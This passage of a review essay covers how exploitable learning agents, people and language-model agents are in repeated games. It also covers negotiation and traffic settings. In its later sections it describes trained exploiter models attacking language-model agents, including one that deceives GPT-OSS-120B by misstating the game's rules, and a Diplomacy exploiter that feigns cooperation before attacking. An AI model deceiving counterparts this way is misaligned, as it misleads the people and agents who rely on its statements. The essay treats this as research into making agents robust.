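Meulemans and colleagues then let two agents that had learned to extort naive learners play each other and go on learning, and both became cooperative. The best reply to a fixed extortioner is to cooperate fully, so each agent's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, and learning moves both in that direction. Two fixed extortioners, by contrast, get only the mutual-defection payoff.

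In the in-context experiments, two agents that had learned to extort adaptive opponents played each other. Each nudged the other towards cooperation during the game, and training then made those changes permanent.

In the full version, the agents went from adapting to extorting to cooperating in one training run. Each learning agent played half of its 100-round games against another learning agent and half against simple opponents whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. They learned to cooperate with each other under both training methods.

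This result depends on several conditions:

- **A mixed population.** A group made up only of learning-aware agents stayed stuck in mutual defection, as did in-context learners that never met the simple opponents.
- **Opponents that agents have to identify from their play.** When the researchers told the in-context learners whom they were facing, the agents had no need to adapt during the game, and they ended up defecting.
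- **Looking only a little way ahead.** LOLA agents that allowed for a few of the opponent's learning steps cooperated. Those that allowed for many steps both tried to extort and earned little. One of these policies, once frozen, did extort a new naive learner.
- **A suitable learning rule.** In a group trained with the M-FOS rule, everyone defected. Pairs of A2C extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some fell back into defection, depending on the random seed.

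In Meulemans and colleagues' mixed groups, the learning-aware agents cooperated with each other but kept extorting the naive ones. An agent can therefore count on mutual extortion for protection only if it can shape its opponent about as well as its opponent can shape it.

### Reciprocators

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, tried to give ordinary learning agents this protection. Their "Reciprocator" gets an extra reward for returning favours and injuries:

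1. It estimates how much the partner's move changed its own expected reward, compared with what the partner usually does in that situation.
2. It estimates in the same way how much its own move changed the partner's expected reward.
3. It keeps a running balance, to which it adds the partner's influence and from which it subtracts its own.
4. At each step, its extra reward is the previous balance times its own current influence on the partner.

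Suppose the balance is −2 because the partner has taken the Reciprocator's coins. A move that lowers the partner's expected reward by 1 then earns the Reciprocator an extra (−2) × (−1) = 2, and the balance rises to −1. A move that raised the partner's expected reward by 1 would instead lose the Reciprocator 2. As the balance approaches zero, so does the reward for further punishment.

A clever opponent might behave a little worse each time until the Reciprocator treats bad behaviour as usual. To prevent this, the Reciprocator updates its estimate of usual behaviour slowly, using a store of many past games.

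Zhou and colleagues tested the agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators average close to −1 and two defectors close to −2.

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against M-FOS | M-FOS's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| LOLA | −1.09 | −1.02 | −1.02 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.06 | −0.98 |

M-FOS exploited the naive learner heavily but gained very little from the Reciprocator, even though it had already practised on thousands of parallel training runs. LOLA resisted M-FOS slightly better than the Reciprocator did, but it needs access to the opponent's policy and learning rule, or a good model of them. The Reciprocator didn't exploit naive learners, scoring −1.03 against one that scored −1.06.

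In the game of Coins, a naive learner playing against a Reciprocator learned to prefer coins of its own colour, and both ended up with positive scores. Zhou and colleagues did not test Reciprocators against M-FOS in Coins because training M-FOS would have taken too much computation. The evidence that Reciprocators resist shaping therefore comes from one small game, and no test trained an exploiter against a trained Reciprocator that had stopped learning.

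Once a partner becomes predictable, its moves no longer differ from what the Reciprocator predicts, so they stop counting as influence. In one experiment, the Reciprocator then drifted into exploiting a cooperative partner until the partner began to defect. The Reciprocator then returned to cooperation, and the cycle repeated. The Reciprocator also needs to see the partner's rewards, which real opponents may hide.

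### Insisting on the larger share

Extortion is unfair by almost any standard. In other disputes, both players want to cooperate but disagree about the terms, as in the grid game where one player has to walk around the other and earns 2 points less. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest how such a pair might settle on roles without talking. After each round, each player infers which weight *w* on the two players' rewards best explains what they both just did, then plans the next round with it. If player 1 has just gone around, both infer a lower weight on player 1's reward, so player 1 is more likely to go around again.

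A player who insists on waiting can therefore teach its partner to expect an unequal split. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues predict that more patient players will get the larger share this way. Because the weight is part of planning, the inequality can also carry over to new grids.

Insisting on unequal terms takes patience because both players get at most 0 in a round where neither gives way. Taking turns would give each player an average of 8 per round, so a player who later gets 9 every round needs at least eight such rounds to make up for each round lost.

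### Flexible players and stubborn ones

Sometimes players disagree over terms even though neither is asking for anything unreasonable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which two players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option gives them 4 and 1, and the other gives them 2 each. Different reasonable principles support different outcomes. The first option gives the highest total, and the second gives the worse-off player the most. Tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two players' payoffs.

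One study trained agents with versions of amTFT, which adds up a partner's gains from defecting and then punishes it. Each version aimed for a particular standard of fairness. Agents cooperated well when they had the same standard but failed badly when their standards differed. In a more complicated coin game, some agents with different standards mistook their partner's idea of fairness for defection and punished it.

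One remedy is to let an agent accept several standards. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, each agent announces which standards it would accept. If the two lists overlap, the agents use a standard chosen at random from the overlap.

| | Player 2 insists on equal payoffs | Player 2 accepts either standard |
|---|---|---|
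| Player 1 insists on the highest total | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 accepts either standard | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Flexible players always get something, but they give their partners a reason to insist. If player 2 is flexible, player 1 gets 4 by insisting and 3 by being flexible. If player 1 is flexible, player 2 gets 2 by insisting and 1.5 by being flexible. For both players, the payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken.

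Stastny and colleagues prove in the 2021 paper that better programming can't remove this conflict. Suppose player 2 aims for equal payoffs, using a policy that forms an equilibrium with a matching policy of player 1, so that both get 2. Because the pair is in equilibrium, player 1 can't get more than 2 by switching to another policy, including one that insists on the highest total. By the same reasoning, player 2 gets at most 1, its payoff under player 1's standard. So when both insist, each gets at most what it would have got by accepting the other's terms. The argument holds only if each player insists on the standard it prefers, a condition the paper doesn't state.

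Player 2 could do better than this limit with a stubborn partner only by letting that partner earn more than 2. Player 1 would then gain by being stubborn, and equal payoffs would no longer be an equilibrium. Exploitability here is measured as the opponent's gain from deviating. A policy that keeps this gain at zero can be robust to other standards of fairness only up to the limit of 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2.

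Players can also do much worse than the limit. If both respond to a deviation by punishing forever, then from some point on neither gets more than its security value.

### Refusing some of the time

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposed a way to use the wide range of outcomes between the limit and complete breakdown. In his example, two players face four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma and can read each other's programs. Full cooperation gives each player 12 points, and full defection gives each 8. One player offers to defect once while the other always cooperates, which would give the defector 14 points and the other player 9. Yudkowsky argues that the other player should refuse, even though 9 points is better than the 8 from full defection, because otherwise everyone who reads its program will make the same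 offer.

But the opponent may sincerely believe that 11 for the player and 13 for itself is fair. Accepting this split would reward players for adopting convenient beliefs about fairness. Yudkowsky proposes accepting something like 10 and 11 instead. The player who considers 12 each fair then gets only 10, but the opponent gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to an equal split. The general rule is to accept less than a fair share only if the opponent also gets less than it would have under fair terms.

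A commenter on the post proposed giving each player exactly what the other considers its fair share, which here means 11 and 12, the same numbers that Stastny and colleagues' limit would give. Another commenter objected that the opponent then gets 12 whether or not it makes the unfair demand, so a slightly spiteful or careless opponent might make it. To discourage the demand, the refusing player has to make sure the opponent loses at least a little by making it. *Cooperative Oracles* later made the idea more formal by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

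Yudkowsky states the rule in terms of outcomes. A comment on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes how players who can only say yes or no can apply it. They refuse with a probability that rises with the unfairness of the demand, so that the opponent's expected payoff falls as its demands grow.

In Chicken, for example, suppose a player who sees that the other driver is committed to going straight swerves with probability *q*. The driver who goes straight gets 4 if the player swerves and 0 if they crash, for an average of 4*q*, compared with 3 if both had swerved. Going straight brings no gain if *q* is 3/4 and a loss if *q* is lower.

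In general, if *F* is the opponent's payoff on fair terms, *D* its payoff when its demand succeeds and *N* its payoff after a refusal, the player should accept with a probability of at most

(*F* − *N*) / (*D* − *N*)

A player can hold Press and Dyson's extortioner with χ = 3 to an average of 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation, by cooperating fully about 73% of the time, in long stretches, and defecting otherwise. That fraction is (3 − 1) / (3.73 − 1). The player's own average falls from 1.91 to 1.67.

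The rule works only if opponents know about it before they decide what to demand. It is also weaker when opponents can find easier victims elsewhere. If one driver in five always swerves and pushers can't tell who they are, the others have to lower *q* from 3/4 to 11/16 to make pushing unprofitable on average. If three drivers in four always swerve, the rest would have to refuse every time just to remove the gain. Yudkowsky adds that a player must consider the opponent's other opportunities. Selling a customer half as much at a lower price doesn't penalize the customer if they can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

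### What refusal costs the refuser

Refusing an extortioner can take a player below its security value in Chicken, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, a player who swerves three-quarters of the time against an opponent who always goes straight averages 0.25 points per round less than its security value. This loss accumulates, so the player's policy is not ε-safe for any fixed ε if the game can go on indefinitely.

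A loss budget can cap the shortfall, but a patient opponent may then wait for the budget to run out. In the table, the budget is 5 points, and the opponent's loss is relative to the 3 points a round it would get if both swerved.

| Chance of yielding to a push | Refuser's shortfall per round | Rounds until the budget is spent | Opponent's total loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.25 | 20 | 0 |
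| 1/2 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 15 |

Once the budget is gone, the player always swerves and the opponent gains 1 point a round. If the player refused 3/4 of the time before that, the opponent has lost nothing by waiting, so it profits immediately. Refusing every time deters the opponent most for the same budget, because the opponent then needs 15 more rounds to recover its losses.

If an opponent honestly believes that it deserves 4 and will never back down, refusing every time leaves both players with nothing. Yielding three times in four gives the yielding player an average of 0.75 and the opponent an average of 3.

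## How people treat a partner who gives way

Whether a player gains by yielding depends on how often its partner yields in return. In the side-route game, always taking the side route is better than playing safe only if the partner takes the side route in more than five rounds out of eight. Experiments give some idea of how often people return a concession, and of what changes when their partner is a machine.

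### Thirty rounds on the grid

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues recruited strangers online and had each pair play one of four grid games for 30 rounds, with about 50 pairs per game. Two of the games were coordination games, in which the players mainly have to fit their moves together. The other two were social dilemmas: the side-route game and the game in which one player has to walk around the other. Players earned bonuses in proportion to their points. They didn't know the number of rounds, so they couldn't plan to defect in the last one.

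The researchers counted the rounds in which both players reached a goal, and plotted the rates without stating percentages. In every game, some pairs settled on a plan that let both score. Most pairs did so often in the coordination games, though a few seldom managed it. In the social dilemmas, most pairs had low rates, but a few cooperated often.

The pairs differed so much that an average describes few of them, so the researchers used a clustering method to split the pairs in each game into a high-cooperation group and a low-cooperation group. They set the method to find two groups, so it would have found two even if cooperation varied smoothly across pairs. The split makes the differences easier to see, but it is not evidence that there are two kinds of people.

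They then tested how well their full model, which switches between a cooperative and a competitive mode, predicted each pair's next round from its earlier rounds. They compared it with two reduced versions that had only one mode each. The table gives the correlation across pairs between the predicted and actual share of rounds in which both players scored.

| Game | Full model | Only competes | Only cooperates |
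|---|---|---|---|
| First coordination game | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Second coordination game | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Going around | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Side routes and middle | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

The reduced models failed in the side-route game because a model with a single mode can't represent the difference between pairs that learned to take the sides together and pairs that kept fighting for the middle. A single mode works better in the coordination games, where even competitors have a reason to coordinate. The full model scored high, but it was given each pair's play so far, so its scores don't show that it could identify cooperative strangers in advance.

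The results also do not show how often players exploited a partner who gave way. When only one player scored in a round, that player may have exploited a partner's concession, or the two may have collided because both wanted the middle.

### Forty minutes face to face

People on the grid moved in turns and couldn't see each other. Lewen, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous dynamics of cooperation and competition in social decision-making*, removed both restrictions. In their laboratory in Göttingen, two players sat on either side of a transparent screen and steered cursors towards targets for two blocks of 20 minutes. They could watch each other but not talk. Three targets were always on the screen:

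- A single target paid 7 cents to the first player to reach it and stay there for a second.
- One joint target paid 5 cents to the first player and 2 to the second, provided that both stayed on it together.
- The other joint target paid the same amounts the other way round.

A player yields in this game by going to the joint target that pays the partner more. If the players alternate between the two joint targets, each averages 3.5 cents per target, the same as if they shared the single targets equally.

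The researchers studied 62 pairs but left out four that changed their behaviour abruptly. The other 58 settled into a stable mixture of single and joint targets within 14 minutes. Fourteen pairs took joint targets almost exclusively, 14 took single targets almost exclusively, and 30 fell in between. Most pairs that changed during the early minutes became more cooperative. Three pairs alternated strictly between the joint targets, however far apart the targets were.

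Players also proposed cooperation without words. While one player was collecting a single target, the other sometimes waited on a joint target, giving up the chance to race for the next single one. The partner accepted 88% of these invitations, and still accepted 79% when the new single target was closer.

Many of the stronger players could have earned more by competing. Lewen and colleagues estimate that a skill advantage of just over 6% made constant competition the most profitable choice for the stronger player, and that the most any stronger player gave up by not competing was €8.70, over 42% of that player's earnings. These estimates come from a model of play under a different strategy, which assumes that the skill gap stays the same. The size of the advantage didn't predict whether a pair competed.

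In the press release *How coordination emerges during real-time social interaction* (Max Planck Institute for Dynamics and Self-Organization, 2025), the study's senior author, Viola Priesemann, concludes that prosocial tendencies can outweigh individual advantage. The paper itself allows for other explanations. Cooperating may have been less tiring or less stressful than racing, or players may have stuck to a habit that worked. Being watched by the partner probably encouraged cooperation too. The sample was also narrow, as 97 of the 116 players were men.

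Cooperation was less risky here than in the side-route game. A joint target gives no reward until both players are on it, so a player who waits there in vain loses only time and can leave at any moment. The high rate of accepted invitations may not carry over to games in which the first player to yield can lose most of its reward.

### When the partner is a machine

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) asked whether people return an AI's cooperation. They ran nine online experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, each of whom played one game once. Some had a human partner, and others knew that their partner was an AI. The AI was a program that cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

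The clearest test is the Trust game. The first player can end the game, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 for itself, which leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth 2 cents. The second player knows that its partner has taken a risk, so it can't excuse defection as self-defence.

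In the first four experiments, 403 people played Trust and just over 200 played each of the other games. The table gives percentages, first for human partners and then for AI partners.

| Game and role | Expected the partner to cooperate | Cooperated | Cooperated, among those who expected cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56, 55 | 74, 78 | 91, 86 |
| Trust, second player | 79, 83 | 75, 34 | 80, 35 |
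| Prisoner's Dilemma | 59, 52 | 49, 36 | 71, 54 |
| Chicken | 67, 70 | 69, 56 | 73, 57 |
| Stag Hunt | 78, 79 | 86, 80 | 98, 91 |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. First players in the Trust game also took the same risk with both. But second players reciprocated the AI's trust less than half as often as a human's.

This difference determines whether trusting is worthwhile. The first player can secure 30 points by ending the game, or get 70 by trusting a partner who reciprocates, so trusting earns more on average if more than 43% of partners reciprocate. People who trusted a human averaged 53 points. The AI averaged 24 when it trusted, 6 fewer than it could have secured by ending the game.

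The Stag Hunt helps to explain the motive. A player who abandons a cooperative partner in this game earns 50 points instead of 100, but finishes ahead because the partner gets nothing. If people had mainly wanted to beat the machine, they would have done this more often against the AI, but the small difference in overall cooperation was not statistically significant. People cooperated less with the AI mainly where defecting would earn them more.

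The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The researchers tested only for lower cooperation with the AI. If they had tested for a difference in either direction, the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken would have fallen just outside the usual 5% threshold.

### Kindness and guilt

A first player in the Trust game may cooperate out of self-interest, hoping to get 70 points instead of 30. Karpus and colleagues therefore designed a game called Reciprocity, in which the second player can take a risk that can't earn it anything extra. If the second player takes the risk, the first player chooses between two stars for each player and four stars for itself. Each star is worth 50 cents.

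In a study of 326 people, participants in the first role began by relying on their partner's kindness at similar rates, 86% with a human and 91% with an AI. When the partner had been kind, 43% returned the favour to a human and 22% to an AI, though these two percentages come from only about 50 people each. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty if the partner was an AI.

It is reasonable not to care about a machine's earnings if nobody benefits from them. In four further experiments with 636 people, the researchers varied what they told participants about the AI. In two of these, the AI's winnings went to the institution it represented, but people still exploited it in the Trust game. In Chicken, more people cooperated than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. An institution is a remote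 beneficiary, and the experiments didn't test an AI playing for a particular person.

Players can't retaliate or build a reputation in a single encounter. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms could draw people into cooperation over many rounds, but cooperation collapsed once people knew their partner was a machine. A machine may therefore be less able than a person to win cooperation through reciprocity, even with the same strategy.

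### Replications in other places

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) repeated the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan and compared these participants with the earlier American ones.

| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player cooperated | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
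| Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperated | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

At the Japanese rate, an AI that trusts its partner averages 39 points in the Trust game, 9 more than it could secure by ending the game. With another population, the same policy earns less than this security value.

On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Guilt may restrain Japanese players, but the study shows only that guilt and restraint are correlated.

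The data do not establish the abstract's claim that exploitation of AI was "absent" in Japan. Across both games, the relevant Japanese players cooperated with 69% of humans and 61% of AIs, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. The data do support the weaker claim that exploitation was less common in Japan than in the United States, though most of the evidence comes from the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gap between the countries could have been due to chance.

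Another Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), found no significant difference in overall cooperation, which was 52% with humans and 49% with AI. But people's reasons for defecting differed, which the cooperation rates alone would not show. People who defected against an AI were more likely to have expected it to cooperate, whereas defection against humans was more often defensive.

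*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, reports that studies often find lower cooperation with machines, but it concludes that AI has no consistent effect on cooperation. The effect depends largely on how the machine behaves and on the setting.

### Playing Chicken with a cautious car

Researchers often apply these results to traffic. LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), the press release for the nine experiments, says that drivers who would let another person go first would not yield to a self-driving car. None of the experiments involved driving, and in Chicken, the game closest to a dispute over right of way, 56% of people still cooperated with the AI.

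*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) gives a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on how people feel about machines. It treats a pedestrian and an approaching car as players in Chicken. Pedestrians usually wait today, even where they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 point to a pedestrian and being hit loses 10,000. The pedestrian should then wait if more than about one driver in 10,000 would fail to stop. If the car always stops, the pedestrian no longer has this reason to wait.

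The argument holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, as Millard-Ball explains in Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*. Pedestrians must also be able to recognise which cars are automated, a point that The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* takes from his paper. While human drivers share the road and the cars look alike, a pedestrian who steps out still risks being hit.

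A car that always stops loses time to others, much as a driver who always swerves in Chicken gives up the larger payoff. Millard-Ball expects this disadvantage to slow automated cars in cities and perhaps hold back their adoption, according to UC Santa Cruz, where he worked. He also sees a benefit, because streets where pedestrians can cross freely may be better places to live.

A car can't deter a pushy pedestrian by refusing unfair demands at random, as a player can with a pushy opponent in other games, because refusing would mean hitting someone. With other cars, it can at least claim a gap before they do.

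*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that exploitation may become the rule if regulations require AI systems to cooperate with every individual user. The review cites a simulation in which an adapting population became less cooperative when the automated agents in it were cooperative enough. Like Millard-Ball's model, the simulation shows what happens if people adapt to their own advantage, but finding out whether road users do this requires observing them.

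### What drivers have done so far

Some drivers say they would push in front of automated cars. A study by the London School of Economics and the tyre maker Goodyear, reported by GeekWire, found that aggressive drivers would probably take advantage of cautious automated cars. The study measured attitudes rather than behaviour on the road. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes actual behaviour, but anecdotes can't show whether people cut off Waymo's driverless taxis more often than other cars.

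Bindley (2025) reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo's cars, long known for extreme caution, now set off the moment a light turns green and sometimes make illegal U-turns. Faster starts leave fewer gaps for others to take, but a car that starts quickly can still brake for anyone who cuts in.

A road experiment for the US traffic safety agency found little sign of exploitation (Jenness, Benedick and colleagues, 2026, *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*). The researchers drove a Cadillac on Maryland highways in 2019, sometimes unmarked and sometimes labelled as self-driving. When the car was labelled, a lit sign showed whether the automation was on or off.

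| Behaviour of nearby drivers | Unmarked car | Labelled car |
|---|---|---|
| Tailgated for at least 20 seconds | 11.1% of followers | 12.2% of followers |
| Cut in with a gap under 0.6 seconds | 11.8% of those moving in ahead | 13.5% of those moving in ahead |
| Moved out of the adjacent lane while passing | 2.5% | 4.8% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and it reflects drivers keeping away from the labelled car. Drivers also tailgated less when the sign showed that the automation was on (9.8%) than when it showed that it was off (14.1%). The cut-in figures are too imprecise to rule out a rise of about five percentage points. More importantly, highways have no crossings where one side has to let the other go first, and few of these drivers would have met a self-driving car before or had a chance to learn that it would give way.

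In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied intersections, where giving way matters more. Fifty New York drivers in virtual-reality headsets met automated cars at intersections without traffic lights. One type of car always yielded, another never did, and a third decided based on the driver's behaviour, using a model trained on human drivers.

The drivers reported hesitating more with the yielding car than with either of the others. It slowed down and crept towards the junction at a constant speed, so they couldn't tell whether it was waiting for them. One recalled, "I just waited there until they eventually went." Another thought the car was being pushy. The car that never yielded was clearer but caused the most stress, and the responsive car caused the least.

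A concession that the other side doesn't recognise can waste time for both, as when two polite drivers each wait for the other at a four-way stop. The confusion may protect a yielding car from exploitation for a while, but it also removes the benefit of yielding. The experiment can't show how long the confusion would last. Yang and colleagues analysed only the drivers' own ratings, although the simulator also recorded how they drove. Each driver met the yielding car just four times, in random order among cars that looked identical, and so had little chance to learn that it would always give way.

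## How exploitable language-model agents are

Language models proved easy to exploit in an early test that rewarded them for disarming. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, built the test from the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players exchange private messages, move military units around a map of Europe and capture supply centres. In the ordinary game, the first player to hold 18 centres wins. Welfare Diplomacy changes three rules:

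- Each year, a player earns one point for every centre it holds beyond its number of units.
- The game ends after a fixed number of years.
- Each player tries to collect as many points as it can, and nobody wins outright.

A player with five centres and two units earns 3 points a year. Disbanding both units raises this to 5 but leaves the centres undefended. All players can do well by disarming early, but a player who keeps an army can then take the others' centres.

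Disarming can be rational. For a simplified map with at least six players, Mukobi and colleagues prove that it is an equilibrium for all players to disband in the same year, provided that the others jointly take the centres of anyone who attacks. The earlier they disband, the more everyone earns. The equilibrium fails only if they disband two years before the end, because an attacker can then profit before the others have time to retaliate.

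The language-model agents received the rules, the state of the board and summaries of earlier messages. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 cooperated well with copies of themselves. To see whether an opponent could profit from this, the researchers assembled an exploiter from two existing players:

1. It played like the GPT-4 agent until the others had ten or fewer units between them, or until three years had passed.
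2. It then switched to a program trained by reinforcement learning on ordinary Diplomacy, and captured centres.
3. Once an exploiter held more than ten centres, or two years remained, it went back to playing like GPT-4, disbanded its units and collected points.

A single such exploiter profited at the other players' expense. The agents left centres undefended, disarmed beside openly aggressive neighbours and did not organise a joint response. They kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters long after the attacks began.

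Two exploiters together conquered more of the map, yet the exploitability score went down. The score for a group of exploiters is the gain of its least successful member:

exploitability = max over groups ( min over members of [ points when the group exploits − points when nobody does ] )

Suppose one exploiter acting alone gains 8 points, while two acting together gain 7 and 3. The total gain rises from 8 to 10, but the score falls from 8 to 3. The score is useful for judging whether every member has a reason to join an attack, but it doesn't measure how much the victims lose.

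The exploiter was not a best response to the agents, so a better one might have gained more. But the researchers played only one game with each group of exploiters and then took the highest score, which favours lucky games. The result is solid evidence that these models failed to deter attacks, but a much weaker measure of how exploitable they are.

### Exploiters trained against a frozen model

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* goes further by training the exploiter against its target. In its main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each privately holds rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then request a number of coins. If the requests add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their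 requests.

Two honest cooperators let the player with the winning hand take all ten coins, so each player earns 100 points in half of the rounds, or 50 per round on average. A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, which are worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing hand, so the security value is 27.5 points per round.

The small exploiter described earlier was a Qwen model, and its large target was GPT-OSS-120B. The same method also worked against GPT-5 nano in a single training run. Both targets ran at low reasoning effort. One of the exploiter's tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it valued the coins more and its partner should ask for less. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this.

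The researchers then trained Qwen agents to cooperate without being such easy targets, using a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes a move more likely if it turned out better than expected for the agent, an amount known as the advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

A(own) + βγ × (sum of the agent's recent advantages) × A(partner)

β sets the strength of the new term, and γ is the discount factor. If recent play has gone well for the agent, moves that help the partner become more likely. If it has gone badly, moves that hurt the partner do. The effect resembles the Reciprocator's running balance of favours and injuries. The method needs the partner's rewards during training but not afterwards.

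| Players in Trust-and-Split | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator and greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, the cooperators fell 10 points below the security value and the Advantage Alignment agents only 1.3. The greedy agents had trained against copies of themselves, however, and had not learned to exploit a particular opponent. A harder test trained a new Qwen model against frozen Advantage Alignment agents. The new model found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate. Because the same training had succeeded against a much larger model, this failure is better evidence of robustness than most failed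 attacks.

It still covers only an exploiter that wants points for itself, not one that would give up points to do harm. Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment ended in greedy play, and three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, broke down entirely.

In all the researchers' games, ordinary reinforcement learning made every model they tried play greedily. Familiar names explain little of the results, because the researchers removed all mention of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the prompts for that game and called its moves A and B, and Trust-and-Split was a new game.

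### A penalty for being exploited

Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026), in *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, try to make agents harder to exploit by changing the training objective. Their method, SEPO, rewards an agent for its payoff and subtracts weighted penalties for being exploited, colluding and harming others. They first trained two small models, Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 4 E4B, to imitate example games, and then applied SEPO.

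One test was an eight-round Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. The reported exploitability is how much more the opponents earn per round than the model does. Against an opponent that always defects, a model that always cooperates scores 5, and each round in which it defects instead lowers the score by 5/8. The brackets show how many exploited rounds would produce each score.

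| Model | Original | After imitation | After SEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5.0 (8 of 8) | 3.125 (5 of 8) | 1.25 (2 of 8) |
| Gemma | 0.625 (1 of 8) | 0.625 (1 of 8) | 0.625 (1 of 8) |

Gemma's score stayed at 0.625, which is exactly what tit-for-tat would get by losing only the first round. Gemma could have improved only by giving up its cooperative first move, so the unchanged score does not necessarily mean the method failed. However, the paper reports this score inconsistently, and one of its tables gives Gemma 0.703 both before training and after SEPO, and 0.828 in between.

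Qwen's improvement is large, but its opponents were two fixed scripts, one of which always defects. The same scripts determined both the training penalty and the final score. Arumugam and colleagues acknowledge that they measure the advantage of this pool of opponents rather than worst-case exploitability. An exploiter that cooperates until the last round, or defects only occasionally, might do better against Qwen than either script.

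It is also unclear whether the penalty caused the improvement. The training compares several runs of the same game and reinforces what did better than average, so a penalty shared by all runs cancels out. Arumugam and colleagues explain this and state that they calculate the penalty separately for each run, but the algorithm they print subtracts one shared penalty from every run. Qwen may instead have learned from its training partners, which included tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Repeating the training without the penalties would show whether they caused the improvement, but the paper doesn't report that comparison for this game.

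### When the moves are called Circle and Square

The Prisoner's Dilemma in that test used the labels "cooperate" and "defect", which often appear with this game in language models' training data. Experiments with such labels have found very different responses to defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 readily forgave occasional defections, while GPT-4 defected permanently after a single one.

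Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, tested how much of this behaviour depends on written reasoning. They paired four open models for 50 rounds and asked each for a move without reasoning. The three large models, with 32 to 72 billion parameters, cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with each other. The small Llama-3-8B almost always defected, and when it played a large model, both soon defected.

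Cooperation broke down in these pairings, but the small model, Llama-3-8B, hardly exploited the large ones. The reported distance between the players' moves and mutual defection implies that a large model could have cooperated in only about three of the 50 rounds on average. It lost 1 point in each of those rounds, so it finished about 3 points below its security value of 50. However, Llama-3-8B was not a best response and played much like a script that always defects. A test against such an opponent misses agents that are exploitable because they tolerate occasional defections.

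The researchers then changed the game's wording but kept its structure. The table shows how often a model cooperated with a copy of itself.

| Wording | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, same two labels | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Neutral description, "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

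The large models no longer cooperated perfectly without the two words. In six social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, they cooperated in at most 39% of rounds. Llama-3-8B's defection also depended on the wording. It had recognised a well-known game, and when the payoffs stayed the same but the name was removed, it cooperated about half of the time. All the games between different models used the original labels, so the large models' quick response to a defector may also depend on those labels.

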